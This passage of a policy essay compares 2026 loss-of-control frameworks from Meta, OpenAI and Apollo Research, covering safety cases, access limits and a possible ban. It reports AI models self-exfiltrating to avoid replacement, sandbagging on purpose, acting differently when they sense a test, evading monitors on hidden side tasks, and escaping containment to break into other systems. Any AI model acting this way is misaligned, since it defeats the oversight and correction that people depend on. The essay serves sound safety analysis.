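The new triggers are easier to reach, because a model only has to be "a material factor" in the outcome to count as contributing substantially. But the responses are weaker. In 2025 Meta promised to pause development while it investigated a model that seemed to enable a scenario, and the new version has no automatic pause. This difference is smaller than it looks, since the old rules also let development resume once Meta had found adequate mitigations. Still, a threshold that always lets a company proceed with safeguards is only as strict as its standard for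 those safeguards, and Meta hasn't yet had to show what it would accept for loss of control.

The critical level covers harm during development, which is a clear improvement. Meta recognises that loss of control may be about as likely in internal deployment as in any other kind.

### Is a failed control a fair stand-in for catastrophe?

In a footnote, Meta assumes that if people could no longer control AI systems, catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because it would be unrealistic to expect the systems to always perform as intended.

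Without this assumption, the new outcomes would struggle to meet Meta's own criteria. A company that can no longer tell whether its next model is safe has not yet suffered any devastating harm. Its position isn't irremediable either, since it could hold the model back until it had better safety tests. The outcomes also don't meet Meta's definition of loss of control, which requires that people cannot feasibly regain control.

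This doesn't count heavily against the approach, since a threshold has to take effect before the harm does.

 

The bigger weakness of a threshold based on whether a model can evade monitoring is that people can lose control even when the monitoring works. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert before the Hugging Face break-in, but staff let the evaluation continue. The threshold would have missed that failure because the agents had not evaded monitoring.

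Meta's tests also measure the model more than the controls on it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses whether the model could defeat monitoring "independent of the current state of monitoring systems" in Meta's own deployments, so the model's rating would be the same even if the monitoring were off. This makes results easier to compare between models, but it means that in practice Meta has a capability threshold with a new justification.

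The choice of testing before deployment as one of the two controls is also questionable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that such testing is necessary but can't be the main control, because Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use inside Anthropic. This supports Meta's decision to protect monitoring as well, and suggests that monitoring may deserve more weight.

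### The controls left for later

Meta names two other controls whose failure might be catastrophic but which it considers too hard to assess for now. One is people's capacity to oversee AI, which they could lose gradually as they come to depend on it and their own skills decline. The other is containment. A model might copy its own weights out of the company, acquire money or computing power, or replicate itself. (Meta also leaves nuclear and radiological risks, and AI control of physical machinery such as drones, for further research.)

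Leaving gradual dependence for later is reasonable, but the case for postponing containment is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute had published staged tests of self-replication a year earlier, and Meta had relevant results of its own. Apollo Research tested Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant, in a scenario where the model learned that a successor would replace it. When strongly prompted to pursue its assigned goal, Muse Spark often copied itself to the successor's server and replaced the successor. Meta reported this as an emerging finding that did not directly inform the model's risk rating. The scenario was artificial and had no realistic monitoring, so the result is a poor guide to the model's behavior in ordinary use, but it is evidence about a capability that Meta's thresholds don't cover.

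On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into another organisation's system. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that this was the third such disclosure by a major AI lab. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* attributes the internet access to a mistake in setting up the test environment. On 7 August US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, questioning Meta's containment, its detection of unusual activity and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

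If people had left the model a way out, it did not need to break out, so the incident is stronger evidence about Meta's ability to contain the model than about the model's ability to escape. But containment is one of the four parts of Meta's definition of loss of control, and the company had no threshold for it.

### Would two assessors agree?

The checkpoints come closer than most loss-of-control thresholds to the standard that Raman and colleagues set. In an example from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model solved 24 of 42 hard software tasks at least once. That was 57%, above the limit of about 50%, so Meta ran further tests. Two assessors with the same tasks should be able to agree on that count.

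They could disagree about the other checkpoint for the same control, which is met if a model can perform much worse on selected tests when an evaluation is designed to elicit this. In April, when testers told the original Muse Spark to underperform on chemistry and biology, its score on those subjects fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge score fell by less than half a point. On a plain reading, the model had met the checkpoint. Meta's report describes the ability as "contained", partly because a simple monitor caught more than 90% of such cases. Detection is relevant to the harder test, but the checkpoint doesn't mention it.

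The harder tests rely on phrases such as "high consistency" and "reasonable confidence". Meta sensibly counts a model as able to evade detection if testers cannot rule this out with reasonable confidence. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has no such rule. But Meta also acknowledges that behavioural tests alone can't rule out a model skilled enough to make the whole evaluation look credible. Depending on how strict they are, assessors could therefore conclude that no advanced model should pass or dismiss the doubt as too remote to be reasonable.

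Meta defines a substantial acceleration in AI progress more precisely. A model would have to saturate at least two recent benchmarks in each of several areas of ability, within six months of each benchmark's release. Outsiders can check this more easily than Anthropic's factor of two because the benchmarks are public. But it is a poor measure of a company's research, since models can saturate a benchmark because it was too easy.

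Some of the numerical limits are very loose. In one test, a model has to complete a main task and a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Meta treats a success rate below 60% as a sign that the monitor effectively constrains the model, so a model that completed both tasks undetected in 59% of runs would still meet the limit. The framework's example limits for behaviour are a score of at least 40% on the honesty benchmark MASK and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions to pursue its goal or avoid being replaced.

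Meta describes the thresholds in its report as reference points that do not automatically determine the risk level, which its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk decide. Outside assessors might therefore agree on every score and still be unable to work out what risk level Meta should assign.

### What Meta concluded about its models

Meta rated both versions of Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for loss of control. It rated both high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and could not rule out a high cyber rating for version 1.1. So far, Meta's misuse thresholds have led to required safeguards, while its loss-of-control thresholds have led only to more testing.

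Meta had a reasonable case, based on capability, for the original model's rating. Meta found the model too weak at software and research to speed up AI development much. The model also struggled to pursue a hidden task alongside its main one, and managed both in 36% of runs without a monitor and 9% with one.

The evidence on behaviour was less reassuring. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of the Agentic Misalignment tests, just under the 50% limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The limit applies only to models that have reached certain capabilities, so it may not have formally applied to Muse Spark. Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or decided the launch.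 That gives some reassurance about the launch decision, but Apollo's finding is an early sign of one of Meta's own scenarios, in which test results stop predicting behaviour in use.

By July the harmful-action rate had fallen to 1.1%. Some of this improvement is probably real, but Meta found that version 1.1 mentioned being tested in about 79% of the runs. The report gives a harmful-action rate of about 4% for the runs in which the model was aware of the test. That is hard to reconcile with the total, because 4% of those runs alone would put the overall rate above 3%. If the 4% belongs instead to the runs where the model did not mention a test, it misbehaved roughly ten times as often in those runs as in the others. Either way, the 1.1% is a better guide to how the model behaves in tests than to how it behaves elsewhere.

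Version 1.1 was also more capable. It averaged 55%, up from 29%, on tests of whether a model can discover and overcome the constraints of its environment. It beat the human baseline on two of four stealth tasks, up from one. On research tasks it outperformed published expert results in 7 of 20 cases, though not reliably. Meta's rating may well have been right, but the margin had narrowed in only about three months.

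### Why Meta changed its position

Meta says it added loss of control because its models were becoming more capable and autonomous. Its announcement of the new framework, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), explains that the company now evaluates how models perform with greater autonomy and whether the controls on them work. In the framework itself, Meta also reports finding that many routes to loss of control pass through the same controls. Together, these points give a coherent account of how a risk Meta might have dismissed as theoretical became one it could test for.

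The timing remains partly unexplained. Meta found that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk, and the model trailed its rivals on several of the relevant tests. So Meta was preparing for later models, which it could also have done in 2025.

New laws probably explain part of the change. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) noted that loss of control was already in California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Several other additions in version 2 closely match SB 53, including a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, summaries of internal-use risks for the authorities, and protection for employees who report dangers. Meta's definition of loss of control also closely follows the wording of the EU Code. This evidence is circumstantial, since the announcement mentions no law, but so many similarities are unlikely to be accidental.

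A change of leadership may also have contributed. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as Meta's first model since it hired Alexandr Wang, and reported that the team had rebuilt Meta's AI systems from scratch over nine months. But nobody has shown that the new team wanted a broader framework, and several rivals' frameworks already covered loss of control by then.

Meta probably had to address loss of control because of SB 53. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds, so the form this took came from Meta's own threat modelling. Under version 2, Meta can remove an outcome that no longer meets its four tests, so it could drop one of its two chosen controls. But it could not easily return to a misuse-only framework while SB 53 remains in force.

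## Is there a workable position between leaving it out and setting a firm limit?

Meta set thresholds for two controls in 2026 and left other routes to loss of control for further research. OpenAI had made a similar but more formal division a year earlier. Apollo Research would instead restrict what AI systems can access, regardless of their capabilities. Since September 2026, OpenAI has been developing a rule that would let a training run continue only if the people responsible can argue convincingly that it is safe enough. None of these designs needs a precise limit on a capability that nobody can measure well, but each also gives companies a way to avoid ever setting one.

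### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sorted dangerous capabilities into two groups. Tracked categories had thresholds, and OpenAI tested for them before each major release. Research categories had no thresholds of their own.

OpenAI would track a capability only if it created a risk that met five criteria. The risk had to be plausible, severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These four criteria closely match Meta's tests, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence. OpenAI also required the risk to be measurable, meaning that testers could build or borrow an evaluation that closely tracks the potential for harm.

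The severity threshold was very high, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An escaped model that did $5 billion of damage would not meet it, although that is well above the minimum for a catastrophe under California's SB 53.

The usual precursors to loss of control ended up in both groups:

| Capability | Group | Response if a model had it |
|---|---|---|
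| Self-improvement | Tracked | Tighter security at High; at Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Self-replication | Research | Move self-replication to the tracked group |
| Sandbagging | Research | Find a better test, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, show that the safeguards would still hold |
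| Long-range autonomy | Research | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, report on safeguards against misalignment |

The earlier version of the framework tracked a single category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI split it into three and kept only self-improvement in the tracked group, in effect demoting self-replication and long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reason was that the threat models for those two (the accounts of how they could lead to harm) were not yet mature enough.

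For a research category, OpenAI promised to work on threat models and tests, and to publish summaries where feasible. It did not have to set a threshold, test every major model, or hold back a release solely because of a result in one of these categories.

The entry for self-replication is especially weak. Self-replication counted only if a model could do severe harm without using any capability that OpenAI tracked elsewhere. A model that hacked its way off a protected server would be using a cyber capability, so the most worrying kind of escape fell outside the category. OpenAI presumably wanted to avoid counting one risk twice, but the rule left the category with little to cover. If a model did qualify, OpenAI's listed response was to start tracking self-replication, so it would have begun writing the threshold after a model had probably crossed it.

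There is still a good case for developing tests first and setting thresholds later, because a company that has to write a threshold before it has a test will probably fall back on vague words like "substantially". OpenAI also put nuclear and radiological weapons in its research categories alongside loss-of-control risks, because it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

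However, a capability can stay in the research group forever. OpenAI promised to review the categories periodically but set no deadline for deciding. Whether a risk is measurable also depends partly on how much the company spends on measuring it, so neglecting the research is enough to keep a capability off the tracked list. It is unclear how much of this research OpenAI has been doing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), but OpenAI says the team remains.

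Meanwhile, the law has changed faster than the categories. In May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It does list loss of control, and it covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal models if the risk is that they will evade oversight. But OpenAI said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach, and most of the precursors in that framework were still research categories.

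On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the older framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin reported. In September OpenAI gave Astra its Critical cyber rating under the old framework, although in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December.

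### Apollo's limits on access

Stix and colleagues at Apollo propose restricting three things that people can control directly, instead of trying to settle which capabilities are dangerous. The deployment context is the task someone uses an AI system for and the setting they use it in. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for acting on the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions determine how the system may use those affordances.

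Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to run its pumps more cheaply. (The example is invented, but the steps are Apollo's.)

The company first asks whether the context is high-stakes. It is, because water supply is critical infrastructure. The company then looks for failures that could spread. Hospitals and some power stations need water, and the water pumps need electricity, so a fault in either the water or the power system could spread to the other and back.

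Next, the company goes through the agent's affordances. To save money, the agent needs sensor readings, a demand forecast and some influence over pump speeds. It doesn't need email, the internet or the chlorine controls, so the company leaves them out. The company then considers everything the agent could do with the affordances that remain. Control over pump speeds, for example, also allows it to empty a reservoir or burst a main with a surge of pressure.

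Permissions deal with those dangers. The company might let the agent vary pump speeds by up to 10% from an approved schedule, require an operator's consent for anything more, and give it no power to silence alarms. Requiring consent can cause delays, because a leak at three in the morning may have to wait for someone to answer the phone. Stix and colleagues also warn that an advanced system could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access. The company could therefore require a second person, who never deals with the agent, to approve any new permission.

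These limits work even if nobody knows whether the agent is misaligned, because they restrict it whether the problem is a faulty software update or a hidden aim. An inspector could check them quite easily by reading the list of permissions and trying to exceed them.

Companies already use measures of this kind, but as safeguards rather than thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggested limiting a model's internet access, credentials and ability to store information. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

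Limits on access leave a gap in a developer's framework, because the water company chooses the permissions and the developer may not know about them. Closing that gap would take contract terms or rules for infrastructure operators. The approach fits internal deployment better, because Stix and colleagues count AI research as a high-stakes context and a developer controls everything its models can reach on its own network.

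Access limits don't always hold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got online from machines that OpenAI had meant to isolate. In another case, agents swapped answers through an internal software store, a use that presumably no one had anticipated. A limit works only if the model can't get past it, so the developer still has to know something about the model's capabilities. Apollo's approach postpones the measurement problem. That is valuable for today's ordinary deployments, but it doesn't remove the problem for the models that people worry about most.

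The limits may also loosen over time. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broader access in more important settings. After a quiet year, the water company might widen the 10% band, and after another it might stop requiring consent at night. Each change could be sensible on its own, but no threshold would mark the point at which the agent had too much control.

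### A safety argument before training continues

Some industries put the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate a dangerous system. The operator writes a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

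OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out what the argument has to cover:

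- **Alignment training.** The team checks its training data and tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** The team secures both the sandbox and the research network around it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and staff must respond to priority alerts within a set time.

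A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. After that, the case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.

The veto is a big change from the 2025 framework, under which an internal advisory group made recommendations and OpenAI's leadership could decide without it. It also makes stopping easier than a majority vote would. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time, but two or more would do so only 50% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the reviewers read the same documents, work for the same company and face the same release dates.

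The guidelines are much less clear about what would make a safety case fail. They describe three events that stop training: a reviewer's veto, a priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time, and the discovery of a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the argument. None of these is a level of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so reviewers need some idea of what is unacceptable before they can judge a safety case. Otherwise, two reviewers could agree on every fact in the case and still disagree about whether it succeeded.

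In June 2026, OpenAI's staff acknowledged an alert and let the evaluation continue, so a rule that pauses work only when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have helped. The rule about new problems might have helped, since agents getting online would undermine any argument that relied on containment, but someone would have had to recognise the alert as that kind of problem.

Commercial pressure can also influence the people who judge the argument. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes two employees who warned top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The new guidelines try to change the incentives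 by making the leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and counting this in performance reviews. This would not help much if the people reviewing the leader's performance also set the deadline.

A decision to stop also achieves little if the model keeps running. In September 2026 a research model escaped a restricted training environment and OpenAI's mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November OpenAI could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, explains that the company has introduced safety cases and that it reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

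### The same doubt under each design

Suppose testers suspect, partway through training, that a model could disable its monitors, but can't confirm it. If this ability belongs to a research category, training continues while researchers look for a better test. Under Apollo's approach, the company cuts the model off from the machines that run the monitors, and training continues. If the company requires a safety case, the training team has to persuade reviewers that the monitors will keep working, or training stops.

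| | Research categories | Limits on access | Safety case before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a training run? | No, unless the company first moves the capability to the tracked group | Only if the run needs access that the limits forbid | Yes |
| Can an outsider check it? | The list is public, but progress on the research may not be | Yes, for one system at a time, if the operator allows an inspection | Only with access to the company's evidence |
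| What does uncertainty do? | Keeps the capability out of the tracked group | Matters less, unless the model might get past the limits | Counts against continuing, if reviewers are strict |
| Can the developer postpone a limit indefinitely? | Yes | It can keep real limits in place, or loosen them one by one | Yes, if it never defines a failing case |

The safety case does best on the points that matter most for loss of control. It applies before release, and it is the only design in which not knowing whether a model is safe is a reason to stop. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check. Under the guidelines, auditors must have enough access to verify the argument, and OpenAI's board committee on safety can see it, but the company still decides who else does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for more from governments, with public institutions evaluating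 models before deployment and supporting independent assessments. But an evaluation just before deployment would come too late to stop a dangerous training run.

Companies could fix the worst fault of each design without solving the measurement problem. A research category could have an expiry date, after which the capability becomes a tracked one unless the company publishes its reasons for waiting. Waiting was already hard to defend for self-replication by the end of 2025, because the UK AI Security Institute had published staged tests. A safety case could state in advance what would invalidate it, such as testers being unable to rule out, with a stated level of confidence, that the model could switch off its monitors. Meta already treats a similar doubt as a reason to assume that a model can evade detection.

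OpenAI's latest proposal would have developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. Combining thresholds with a burden of proof is promising, but the proposal does not specify the thresholds or what a developer must do to pass.

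### The case for prohibition

People who want an outright ban object that all of these designs let companies keep building systems that could escape control. Stix and colleagues, who don't call for a ban, provide some of the best support for this objection. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, everything they need to cause a loss of control if misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. They think at least one of these triggers is highly likely to occur eventually. They propose permanently keeping this vulnerability from turning into an actual loss of control, through monitoring, restrictions on what systems can do and emergency plans.

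The safeguards would have to work permanently, and even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. If they had a hypothetical 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be about 39%. On this view, it is sensible never to enter the state of vulnerability, because even a rule that manages it well only delays the disaster.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The arithmetic partly supports him, because if the yearly chance of failure started at 1% and halved every decade, the cumulative chance would level off at about 18%. Eventual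 failure is therefore not inevitable if safety keeps improving faster than the danger grows. But few people would call an 18% risk tolerable, and nothing guarantees that safety will keep improving that fast.

Amodei also runs a company that a ban would stop, which is a reason to discount his reply somewhat. But the difficulty of writing a ban independently supports it. A government would have to define which systems to prohibit, and a definition based on the ability to escape control would need the same tests that thresholds lack. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but it would catch some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that needed less.

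The reply depends largely on what "required" means. If the developer alone decides whether to hold a model back, the reply works only if the developer is willing to do so, and the warnings that OpenAI's executives set aside are a reason not to rely on that. The objection is therefore strongest against a research category with no expiry date. It is much weaker against a safety case that states what would count as failure and that an outside body has the power to enforce, because such a rule already prohibits training by default and allows it only once the developer has met the burden of proof. Supporters of a ban could still argue that no developer can meet that burden today, but they would then be arguing about the evidence in a particular case.
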